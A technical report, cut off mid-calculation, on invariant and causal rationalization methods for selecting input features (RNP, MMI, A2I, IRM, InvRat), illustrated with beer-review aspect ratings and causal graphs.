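# Invariant and causal rationalization: selecting input features whose link to the label is not spurious

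## How rationale models select and predict

A rationale model is a classifier that first selects a small part of its input, called the rationale, and then predicts the label from the rationale alone. In a text, the rationale may be a few words or a sentence. In a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, it is a subset of the nodes and edges. The rationale serves as a built-in explanation because the model computes its prediction from it. Most other methods of explaining a neural network start from a trained classifier and estimate which inputs mattered to it, and the estimate can be wrong.

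Researchers usually train rationale models to select a short passage that predicts the label accurately. A passage can meet this goal even if it only tends to appear alongside the real reason for the label. Researchers working on invariant and causal rationalization look for training objectives that make the model select causal features, the parts of the input that determine the label, and leave out spurious features, which only correlate with the label in the training data.

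### The beer reviews

Much of this research uses a dataset of 1,586,259 reviews from the beer-rating website BeerAdvocate, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Each reviewer writes free text and rates the beer's look, smell, feel, taste and overall quality. Papers on rationales mostly use the look, smell and feel ratings, which they call appearance, aroma and palate, and train a separate model for each. The aroma model takes the entire review as input and predicts whether the aroma rating is good or bad. If it works as intended, its rationale is the sentence about aroma.

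Checking that requires knowing what each sentence is about. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowd workers to label the sentences of 1,000 reviews, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer, and these two agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Researchers normally train rationale models without such labels and use them to score the results.

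### From review to prediction

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the basic design, which later papers call RNP. It has two neural networks, an extractor (called the generator, explainer or selector in other papers) that selects the rationale and a predictor that predicts the label. For a review X with words x₁, …, xₗ, the model works as follows.

1. The extractor takes the whole review as input and outputs, for each word, a probability of selecting it.
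2. The model draws a binary mask M = (m₁, …, mₗ) from those probabilities, with 1 for a word it keeps and 0 for a word it drops.
3. It multiplies mask and review word by word, Z = M ⊙ X, which blanks out every dropped word. Z is the rationale, and the dropped words make up the complement.
4. The predictor takes Z as input and outputs a probability for each label.
5. In training, an algorithm compares this output with the true label and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

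In one review from Lei and colleagues, a beer gets five stars for appearance, and the rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data doesn't mark that phrase, so the extractor learns which words to select only from how well the predictor does with them. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the mask because each entry is either 0 or 1, so researchers estimate the extractor's gradient from sampled masks or with a smooth approximation such as the Gumbel-softmax.

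### The training goal

The standard goal is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Mutual information, written I(Y; Z), measures how much knowing the rationale Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, state the criterion as

maximize I(Y; Z) over masks M, where Z = M ⊙ X and M is short and continuous.

Mutual information splits into two entropies, that is, two amounts of uncertainty:

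I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

The data fix H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, so maximizing I(Y; Z) means minimizing H(Y | Z), the uncertainty left once the rationale is known. Computing that directly would take the true probabilities, which nobody has. What a training run can compute is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, spell out the link:

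cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D(true ‖ predicted).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two match. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach on a given kind of rationale is therefore H(Y | Z), so training both networks to minimize cross-entropy approximates MMI. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still gives this as the standard objective. The 2016 model instead predicted numerical ratings and minimized squared error.

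With no limit on length the best mask would keep the whole review, since no part of a text holds more information than all of it. Training therefore adds a penalty on the mask:

Ω(M) = λ₁ · | (m₁ + … + mₗ)/l − s | + λ₂ · Σₜ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |.

The λ₁ term pushes the share of selected words towards a preset level s, such as 10%, whereas Lei and colleagues had penalized the number of selected words. The λ₂ term counts the switches between selected and unselected words. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review produce two switches and three scattered words produce six, so the extractor tends to select phrases. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues dropped the soft penalty and made the extractor choose one unbroken stretch of fixed length, because the older models in their comparison did much worse with the soft version.

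Minimizing cross-entropy matches MMI only at the global optimum, which training often fails to reach, and only if both networks are flexible enough. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a review with two sentences, A and B, of which A is more informative. Suppose the extractor starts by selecting B. The predictor then learns to work from B alone. It makes larger errors when given A, because it hasn't been trained on sentences like A, and those errors push the extractor back to B. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, both networks lose 1 if they settle on A, 2 if they settle on B, and 10 or 20 if they mismatch, so neither gains by switching alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking. They attribute it to the loss being concave in the selection probabilities once the predictor has fully adapted to the extractor,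 which means "always select B" can be a local minimum even though "always select A" has a lower loss.

### Why a palate sentence predicts the aroma score

In beer reviews, text about one aspect can often predict the rating of another, and the average correlation between two ratings in the same review is 0.64. Chang and colleagues include a review of a sour Belgian beer with a positive smell score. Its smell sentence mentions funk, earthy aromas and lemon peel, its palate sentence begins "similar to the aroma, lots of funk", and its closing verdict is also favourable. A reader could guess the aroma rating quite well from the palate sentence alone. When McAuley and colleagues trained simple rating predictors on whole reviews, "skunky" was among the strongest signs of a one-star rating for every aspect, though the word describes only smell.

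Liu and colleagues attribute the correlation between comments on taste and comments on smell to a hidden common cause, such as whether the beer comes from a reputable brand. The same reasoning applies to palate. A good brewer tends to make beer that both smells good and feels good in the mouth, so reviews that praise one often praise the other.

Lei and colleagues knew of the problem and filtered the data to remove it. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews on which the regression did worst, about 80,000 to 90,000 of roughly 1.5 million. They trained on these decorrelated subsets and tested the extractors on a separate set of roughly 1,000 reviews with labelled sentences. Between 79% and 96% of the selected words were in sentences about the right aspect. These results are partly due to the filter, which works only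 when the competing aspects have also been rated. Papers on causal selection therefore often use the correlated reviews on purpose. In one such review, described by Liu and colleagues, the reviewer could make out only "a malty cherry whiff", and RNP's aroma model predicted the right label but selected only words about palate.

### Faithfulness, human agreement and accuracy on new data

That rationale correctly shows which words the predictor received, even if it seems like a bad explanation. The model does not pass unselected words to the predictor, so they cannot contribute to its output. Yu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion"; this report calls it the exclusion guarantee. Attention lacks this guarantee because it weights all the words and mixes them together, so a word with a low weight can still change the prediction.

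The guarantee has a gap because the extractor takes the whole review as input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, note that an extractor could predict the label itself and encode it in the mask, for instance by selecting words near the start for one class and near the end for the other. The predictor could then recover the label just from the positions. To test whether masks carry such information, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from its mask alone. For RNP, the classifier's accuracy was 69% on movie reviews (chance is 50%) and 41% on news articles in four classes (chance is 25%). They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses the information. However, nothing in the training prevents it from doing so. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*,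 give an extreme and admittedly cherry-picked example in which RNP correctly predicts a positive appearance rating with only a full stop as its rationale.

Discussions of such cases confuse three properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Human agreement is the overlap between the rationale and the words people marked as the reason for the label. It is usually scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model selected). Accuracy on out-of-distribution data is how often the model is right on data from a different distribution than the training data, such as reviews from another environment, like a brewery whose beers smell wonderful but feel watery.

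An aroma model that selects the palate sentence and predicts from its content is faithful, but its human agreement on that review is zero. Its accuracy holds up as long as palate and aroma are correlated and drops when they are not. Chang and colleagues make the same point about MMI in general, arguing that the features it selects may faithfully explain the model's behaviour without explaining how input and label are related. A model can also agree with human annotations without being faithful. For example, an extractor could always select the aroma sentence, but infer the label from the palate sentence and signal it by keeping or dropping a comma. Human agreement would be close to perfect, but the explanation would be misleading.

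A high F1 is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people's judgements should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, for example when a judge is shown one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

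### Causal graphs and conditional independence

"Determines the label" and "only correlates with it" need a more exact meaning, and the papers get it from causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph implies statements of conditional independence. A and B are independent given C if, for anyone who already knows C, learning B does not change the probability of A:

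P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

Three small patterns of arrows are enough to determine which of these statements hold. In a chain, one variable influences another through a middle variable, as in brewer's quality → aroma text → aroma label. Quality predicts the label, but it adds no information once the aroma text is known. In a fork, one variable causes two others, as in palate text ← brewer's quality → aroma text. The two texts are correlated overall, but not among beers from brewers of equal quality.

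Conditioning on a collider, an effect shared by two causes, can instead make those causes dependent. Suppose good aroma and good palate were independent, each with probability one half, and a shop stocked every beer that had at least one of them (good aroma → stocked ← good palate). Across all beers, the chance of a good aroma is one half whatever the palate. Among stocked beers, it is two thirds overall but one for beers with a bad palate. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a place in the shop's catalogue, can also create a dependence, and DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* works through an example of this on a larger graph.

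D-separation combines these patterns into one rule. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C. If C blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them, and they are independent given C.

In the paper on d-separation, Liu and colleagues draw a path from the comments on taste to the smell label. With palate in the place of taste, and the brewer's quality as the hidden cause, it becomes:

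palate text ← brewer's quality → aroma text → aroma label.

When C is empty, the path is open, so the palate sentence predicts the aroma label. When C contains the aroma text, the path is blocked and the palate sentence adds no information. In this graph, the palate text can therefore never carry more information about the label than the aroma text does. For a perfectly trained MMI model with enough room for the aroma passage, selecting the palate passage instead would not improve prediction, so errors of this kind come from interlocking and tight length limits. Liu and colleagues point to local optima. In the graph in *Invariant Rationalization*, by contrast, the reviewer's overall verdict is an effect of the smell score and can predict that score exactly as well as the smell sentence can, so even perfect training gives MMI no basis for choosing between them.

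The strength of this argument depends on the arrow from aroma text to aroma label. Liu and colleagues justify this arrow by saying that annotators assign the label after reading the comments on aroma. On BeerAdvocate, though, the reviewer who wrote the comments also gave the rating, after drinking the beer. It is at least as natural to draw the beer's smell as a common cause of the aroma text and the label. In that graph, the aroma text no longer blocks the path from palate text to label, so a palate sentence can still add a little information about the smell when the aroma sentence is vague or incomplete.

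## Which features count as spurious

In a beer review, the aroma sentence, the palate sentence and the closing verdict can all predict the aroma score, but for different reasons. A feature can be related to the label in four ways:

- The feature can cause the label. If someone reads a review and scores the aroma from it, the aroma sentence is a cause of the score.
- The label can cause the feature. A reviewer who has already chosen a score may write a closing verdict to match it.
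- A hidden common cause can link the two, in the way that a good brewer links the palate sentence to the aroma score.
- The extractor can link them through its own selections. A full stop has nothing to do with aroma, but it predicts a good score if the extractor keeps full stops in positive reviews and drops them from negative ones.

Causal rationalization methods try to select the features that cause the label and count all others as spurious. Papers differ on which non-causal links between features and the label occur in real reviews. This matters because a training objective that removes one kind of link can leave another in place.

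### A cause, an effect and a bystander

Chang and colleagues construct an example in which MMI cannot distinguish a cause from two spurious features. The label Y is the smell score. The three features are X₁ for the smell sentence, X₂ for the overall verdict and X₃ for the palate sentence. Each is 1 if favourable and 0 if not.

1. X₁ is 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Y has the same value as X₁ with probability 0.9.
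3. X₂ has the same value as Y with probability 0.9.
4. If X₁ and X₂ agree, X₃ has their shared value. If they differ, X₃ is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

X₁ predicts Y with probability 0.9 by construction. For X₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y=1 | X₂=1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

For X₃, suppose that Y is 1. Then X₁ and X₂ are each 1 with probability 0.9, independently of each other. They are both 1 with probability 0.81 and differ with probability 0.18, so

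P(X₃=1 | Y=1) = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.9,

and Bayes' rule again turns this into P(Y=1 | X₃=1) = 0.9. Any one of the three features removes about 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. An MMI extractor with room for only one of them has no reason to prefer the smell sentence. Chang and colleagues break the tie with data from a second environment, as the next section explains.

The exact tie depends on the numbers. If the verdict matched the score with probability 0.95, MMI would prefer the verdict. If the extractor could select two features, MMI would choose both the smell sentence and the verdict, even though the verdict is spurious. X₁ and X₂ together remove about 0.74 bits of uncertainty about the score, because when both are favourable the score is good with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

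X₃ is meant to be neither a cause nor an effect of the label Y, and no arrow connects them directly. But X₃ depends on X₂, which is an effect of Y, so X₃ is an indirect effect of Y. That is an odd way to model a sentence about palate, which reviewers usually write before the verdict. A model with a hidden common cause would be more natural.

### A hidden common cause

In the d-separation paper, Liu and colleagues work through such a case with taste and smell. U is 1 if the beer comes from a reputable brand and 0 otherwise, with equal probability. The taste comments T and the smell comments S each match U with probability 0.9, and the smell label Y matches S with probability 0.9. The causal graph has no arrow between T and Y.

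Suppose the taste comments are favourable. The brand is then reputable with probability 0.9, so

P(S=1 | T=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

P(Y=1 | T=1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

A model that reads only the taste comments would predict the smell label correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 90% from the smell comments. The gap is wider when measured in bits of information about the label, at 0.20 against 0.53. The taste comments add nothing once the model has the smell comments, whereas the verdict in the previous example still improved the prediction.

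Even a perfectly trained MMI model can therefore wrongly select an effect of the label, so it matters whether reviews contain such effects.

### Can a review contain effects of its label?

Chang and colleagues say yes, since they treat the verdict as an effect of the smell score. Liu and colleagues assume that the label does not affect anything in the input, and one direction of their theorem on conditional independence depends on this. They reason that annotators label finished texts and do not edit them afterwards. They list exceptions, including a dataset of coloured images in which people first label each image and then edit it according to the label, and time-series data when annotators change how they collect later data in light of earlier labels. BeerAdvocate does not fit their account either, because its reviewers gave the scores themselves.

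Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give a rule for deciding whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. The text is the cause if it exists first and someone produces the label from it, and the label is the cause if the author has it in mind and writes the text because of it. The direction can differ within a single task, since an author's intention causes the text, but an outside annotator's guess at that intention is an effect of the text. Jin and colleagues count review sentiment as a cause of the text, because the author's opinion led to the review. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise treat a film's star rating as a cause of the review, but treat the number of "helpful" votes on a product review as an effect of its text.

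A reviewer might give the smell 4.5 out of 5 and only then write the review. The verdict is then an effect of the score, as Chang and colleagues assume, but the aroma sentence is too. Nothing in the review caused the score, so a method that rejected every effect of the label would have nothing left to select. The assumption of Liu and colleagues fails completely. Their graph fits a reader who scores someone else's text. The graph in *Invariant Rationalization* fits a reviewer who describes the smell, then settles on a score, then writes the verdict. For many reviewers, though, the impression of the beer is probably a common cause of the aroma sentence, the score and the verdict.

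Some sentences are clearly effects of the recorded score, though. A restaurant review in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes the words "I only gave them one star". If the reviewer had entered two stars, the sentence would be different. It reveals the rating but doesn't explain what was wrong with the restaurant. A dataset with many such sentences breaks the no-effects assumption, and MMI would readily select them.

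Lyu and colleagues also try to estimate how often the rating comes first. They rely on the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They score the sentiment of each sentence, then compute two averages for each review, one over all its sentences and one over only the most extreme sentence and the last. If the star rating is closer to the overall average, they infer that the reviewer weighed the evidence in the text and then chose a rating. If it is closer to the peak-end average, they infer that the reviewer chose the rating first and wrote the text to justify it. By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

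These shares are weak evidence. The test assigns every review to one side, however small the difference, so an invalid test might also produce a split near half. Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers what they had done. Still, their work makes it plausible that one dataset mixes both directions, in which case no single graph is right for all of it.

The choice of causal graph determines which independence condition a predictor should satisfy. Veitch and colleagues consider a feature that should not affect predictions, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict its rating from text. If the rating causes the text, a predictor unaffected by genre will have predictions independent of genre among films with the same rating. If the text causes the rating and a hidden common cause links the rating to genre, the predictions should be independent of genre overall. The two conditions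 usually conflict, and training for the wrong one can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues also show that selection can create a correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, genre will predict rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

They also let the analyst decide which correlations are spurious for a given use. That seems right for the beer reviews, because researchers score rationales against annotations that mark sentences by topic. An aroma model that selects the palate sentence has made a mistake because the sentence is about palate, regardless of the direction of causation.

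### Correlations that the extractor creates

So far the correlations have all been present in the data. An extractor can also create one that the data lack. Suppose that every review contains a full stop and that half the reviews are positive. The presence of a full stop then tells a reader nothing about the label. Now suppose the extractor selects a full stop from 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Among rationales that contain a full stop,

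P(Y=1 | full stop selected) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

The full stop now predicts the label as well as the smell sentence did in the three-feature example.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers usually treat the pairs of rationale and label seen in training, which is as samples from P(Z, Y). A particular extractor g selected those rationales, so the pairs come from P(Z, Y | g). A pattern T that is independent of the label in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y), may still depend on the label given g.

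Liu and colleagues explain this with a collider. Training updates the extractor using both the selected pattern and the label, so the trained extractor is an effect of both, and conditioning on it can make them dependent. This explanation covers only the reviews used in training, because new reviews did not influence the extractor. The earlier d-separation paper gives a simpler explanation that also covers new reviews. The extractor reads the whole review, so the aroma text affects both the mask and the label, forming a fork (mask ← aroma text → label). Researchers call the resulting failure degeneration.

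The d-separation paper also includes an experiment that deliberately causes this failure. Liu and colleagues first trained RNP's extractor to select the first word of positive palate reviews and leave it out for negative ones, and stopped once it did this correctly about 75% of the time. They then trained the whole model as usual. It predicted 87.6% of labels correctly, but its rationales had an F1 of only 8.8 out of 100 against the human annotations. When they stopped the first stage at about 67%, the F1 was 42.7 and the accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.9%, so the meaningless rationales in the first run could not have been detected from prediction accuracy.

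This can happen without a rigged start. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested L2X, which also trains an extractor and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. It classified the digits with 96% accuracy while selecting only one pixel per image. The pixel's position can serve as a code for the digit, which its brightness alone cannot identify. Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes can be optimal. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalty rises with each selected feature. The proof does not carry over directly to the beer models, because their penalty aims at a preset length, but those models can still choose among more than enough different selections to encode the label.

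Liu and colleagues' main evidence is a different experiment. They trained an extractor on beer reviews with only the penalties on its mask, so it selected about a tenth of each review without regard to the label. They then trained a predictor to classify aroma from these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to a predictor trained on full reviews. When they gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor, it reached only about 58%. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

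The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that extractors create correlations. The high training accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews, but a code such as "a full stop means positive" should have, because the same extractor selected the fragments there. The extractor also never received any labels, so it could not have learned a code. The predictor probably memorized individual fragments instead. Jethani and colleagues show that a perfectly trained predictor learns the true relation between fragments and labels if the selection is random and independent of the input, so random selection alone does not create a false relation. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments. The experiment does show that high training accuracy is poor evidence of a good rationale.

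### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called A2I, which adds a third network, the attacker. Like the extractor, the attacker selects words from the review, but it is trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. Z is the extractor's rationale, Z_A is the attacker's selection, and CE is cross-entropy. With two classes, training alternates between two steps.

1. The attacker changes to minimize CE(1 − Y, predictor(Z_A)), which rewards it for selections that the predictor assigns to the wrong class.
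2. The extractor and predictor minimize CE(Y, predictor(Z)), as in RNP. The predictor alone also minimizes CE([0.5, 0.5], predictor(Z_A)), which trains it to treat the attacker's selection as uninformative.

Suppose the extractor has been selecting full stops from positive reviews. The attacker can select full stops from negative reviews, and the predictor will classify them as positive. The second step then lowers the predictor's confidence that full stops indicate a positive review. If the extractor had selected a phrase of praise that occurs only in positive reviews, the attacker would find no such phrase in a negative one.

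Many reviews mix praise and criticism, so the attacker will sometimes find real praise in a negative review. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens if the extractor selects a phrase from every positive review that has it and the attacker selects it from every negative review that has it. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain the phrase. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

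1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂)).

The formula gives 0.75 or more for any phrase at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor still classifies real praise correctly. But it also gives 0.75 for the full stop, which is equally common in both classes, so the predictor's confidence in it would settle there rather than at the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues want. A2I therefore does not erase the code, but it lets the extractor lower its loss by switching to a phrase found only in positive reviews, for which the formula gives 1.

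Liu and colleagues tested A2I on the decorrelated beer reviews to study correlations that were not already in the data. They trained models for three aspects at three rationale lengths. Adding A2I to RNP raised the F1 against human annotations in all nine cases, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for appearance with about 10% of the words selected. On hotel reviews the gains were 4.6 points for location, 4.8 for cleanliness and 13.6 for service. A2I also improved FR, a stronger model in which the extractor and predictor share an encoder, though the gain for hotel location was only 0.2 points. They ran each text experiment with a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be noise, but a gain in every comparison with RNP is unlikely to be luck. On two graph datasets, where they averaged five seeds, adding A2I to RNP raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 and from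 43.2 to 44.6, but these gains are no larger than the spread between RNP's own runs.

As a more direct test, Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker could flip a prediction. It succeeded very often against ordinary RNP and about half the time against RNP with A2I. They take this to mean that RNP had learned meaningless patterns and A2I had not. Both conclusions need some caution. An attacker can also flip an appearance prediction by selecting a real complaint about taste, in which case the predictor has confused the topics rather than learned a meaningless pattern. A2I also trains the predictor to output even odds on whatever the attacker selects, so a success rate near 50% partly reflects the training objective.

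Liu and colleagues see an advantage when the attacker selects a complaint about taste from a review that praises the beer's appearance. The predictor then learns to treat taste as neutral, which should steer the extractor back to appearance. But this works only on reviews in which the two aspects disagree. Such reviews are less common in the original, correlated data, so A2I has fewer useful examples where the palate sentence is most likely to be mistaken for the aroma sentence.

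## Invariance across environments as a selection criterion

The link between palate sentences and the aroma score varies from brewery to brewery, whereas the aroma sentence should predict the score about equally well for all breweries. Invariance methods use this difference to separate causal features from spurious ones. They take training data from several environments and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in each. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, two environments that share a task but differ in vocabulary and style.

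The usual goal is a model f whose loss is low even in the environment where it does worst:

minimize over f: max over e of Rᵉ(f).

Rᵉ(f) is the average loss in environment e, and the maximum is taken over environments that include some with no training data. Since nobody can compute that maximum, researchers look for a relation that holds in every training environment and assume it will also hold in new ones.

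### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that the label is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. This holds if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label. The procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

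1. For every subset of the features, test whether a regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the features that all the remaining subsets share.

The true set of causes passes its test with a probability the analyst chooses, such as 95%. When it passes, every feature shared by all passing subsets is a true cause, so the procedure has at least a 95% chance of returning no false causes. However, it often returns very few features. With only one environment, the empty set passes and the procedure returns nothing. It also has to test every subset, which means 1,024 tests for ten features and more than 10³⁰ for a review of a hundred words.

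### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a method for inputs such as images, where no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label. Their method, IRM, learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into new features, and a classifier w that predicts from those features. The objective has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

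subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss in e than w.

The constraint makes this problem hard to solve because checking it requires finding the best classifier for each environment, and those classifiers change whenever Φ changes.

A small regression example from the paper shows what the constraint rules out. X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ an effect:

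- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. When the regression uses both features, X₂ gets most of the weight, and its coefficient rises from 0.909 to 0.952. Only the regression on X₁ is both useful and invariant. A model trained on the pooled data would rely mostly on X₂, and its error would be enormous in an environment where something else set X₂ to a million.

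For practical training, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that stays at 1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. It is zero if they are already at the best scale. In the regression example, using X₁ as the prediction of Y gives a derivative of zero in both environments. Using 0.952·X₂ gives zero in the first environment and about −1.8 in the second, so the model incurs a penalty. The classifier w has to stay fixed. Otherwise, training could divide Φ by a thousand and multiply w by a thousand, which would leave every prediction unchanged but almost eliminate the penalty.

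Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by training models to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test data. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test data. IRM's model was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that the remaining differences between the environments were too small to estimate from the available images, a problem that also arises for text, as discussed below.

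The main theorem in "Invariant Risk Minimization" covers only linear models. For d inputs and a representation of rank r, it requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, which comes to 100 environments when d is 100 and r is 10. Arjovsky et al. could not prove a nonlinear version, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### Selecting words instead of learning a representation

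In IRM, every word of a review can affect every feature of the representation, so we can't identify words that the model ignored. A mask guarantees that the words it drops can't affect the prediction, but it also limits what the model can separate. IRM's linear theorem allows causes and effects to be mixed together in the input, as long as some linear function recovers the causes. A mask can only keep or drop each word, so it can't cleanly separate smell from feel in a remark such as "smells as rich as it feels".

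In theory, selection can need far fewer environments. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) show that two environments can be enough for models that keep or drop whole input variables, even when the relations are nonlinear. They contrast this with IRM, which needs at least as many environments as inputs even in the linear case, and they consider IRM's advantage over ordinary training unclear. But their model keeps the same variables for every example, whereas a rationale model selects different words from each review, and a position such as "the twelfth word" has no stable meaning across reviews.

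IRM's practical penalty also merges the classifier into the representation. A rationale model has to keep its extractor and predictor separate, or it would predict from the whole review. It therefore needs another way to measure invariance.

### Invariant rationalization

Chang and colleagues measure it with a second predictor. Their method, InvRat, adds one constraint to the MMI criterion. With E for the environment, the objective is

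maximize I(Y; Z) over masks M, subject to Y ⊥ E | Z,

where Z = M ⊙ X is short and continuous as before. The constraint means that, for anyone who has read the rationale, learning which environment the review came from adds nothing about the label. Chang and colleagues suggest the beer's brand as a possible environment, since some brands are better on appearance and others on palate. If the rationale is the palate sentence, knowing the brand still helps to guess the aroma score. If it is the aroma sentence and the method's assumptions hold, the brand no longer helps.

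In terms of entropy, extra information can only reduce uncertainty, so H(Y | Z, E) is never larger than H(Y | Z). The two are equal exactly when Y is independent of E given Z. The constraint is therefore the same as requiring the gap

H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, E)

to be zero. As with MMI, training can approximate each entropy by a predictor's cross-entropy, so InvRat trains two predictors. The environment-agnostic predictor fᵢ receives only the rationale, and the environment-aware predictor fₑ receives the rationale and the environment. Call their losses Lᵢ and Lₑ. The extractor g then has to keep Lᵢ low and the difference between the losses small:

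min over g and fᵢ, max over fₑ: Lᵢ + λ · h(Lᵢ − Lₑ).

The weight λ sets how much the gap counts, and h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t or h(t) = max(t, 0). The choice of h matters when fₑ is undertrained and temporarily has the larger loss. With h(t) = t, the extractor could then lower its objective by selecting words that raise fₑ's loss further, which max(t, 0) prevents.

One training step can run as follows.

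1. Draw a batch of reviews from both environments, with their labels and environment numbers. Chang and colleagues used batches of 500.
2. The extractor selects a rationale from each review.
3. Both predictors predict the label from the rationale, and fₑ also receives the environment number. This gives Lᵢ and Lₑ for the batch.
4. Each predictor takes a gradient step to lower its own loss. For fₑ this is the "max" in the formula, since lowering Lₑ widens the gap.
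5. The extractor takes a gradient step to lower Lᵢ + λ · h(Lᵢ − Lₑ).

Suppose the extractor has been selecting palate sentences, and palate predicts aroma better for one brand than for the other. The environment-aware predictor learns to give palate more weight for that brand, so its loss falls below the other predictor's. The last step then pushes the extractor towards words for which knowing the brand does not improve the prediction. After training, only the extractor and fᵢ are used.

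*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) also recasts invariance as a game, but with one classifier for each environment. The model predicts with the average of these classifiers, and training adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the model's loss in that classifier's environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no change to a single classifier can reduce the loss in its environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages found at equilibria are exactly IRM's invariant predictors if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Under that condition, changing one classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier, so at equilibrium the average must be the best choice in every environment. A second theorem lets them skip learning the representation, but it assumes that the representation can be inverted. A mask that drops words cannot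 be inverted, so this shortcut does not apply to rationales.

### How small the signal can be

In the three-variable example, the smell sentence X₁, the verdict X₂ and the palate sentence X₃ each predicted the score Y with probability 0.9. Chang and colleagues add a second environment in which favourable smell sentences are slightly more common, with P(X₁=1) = 0.6 instead of 0.5. Nothing else changes. A good score now has probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives

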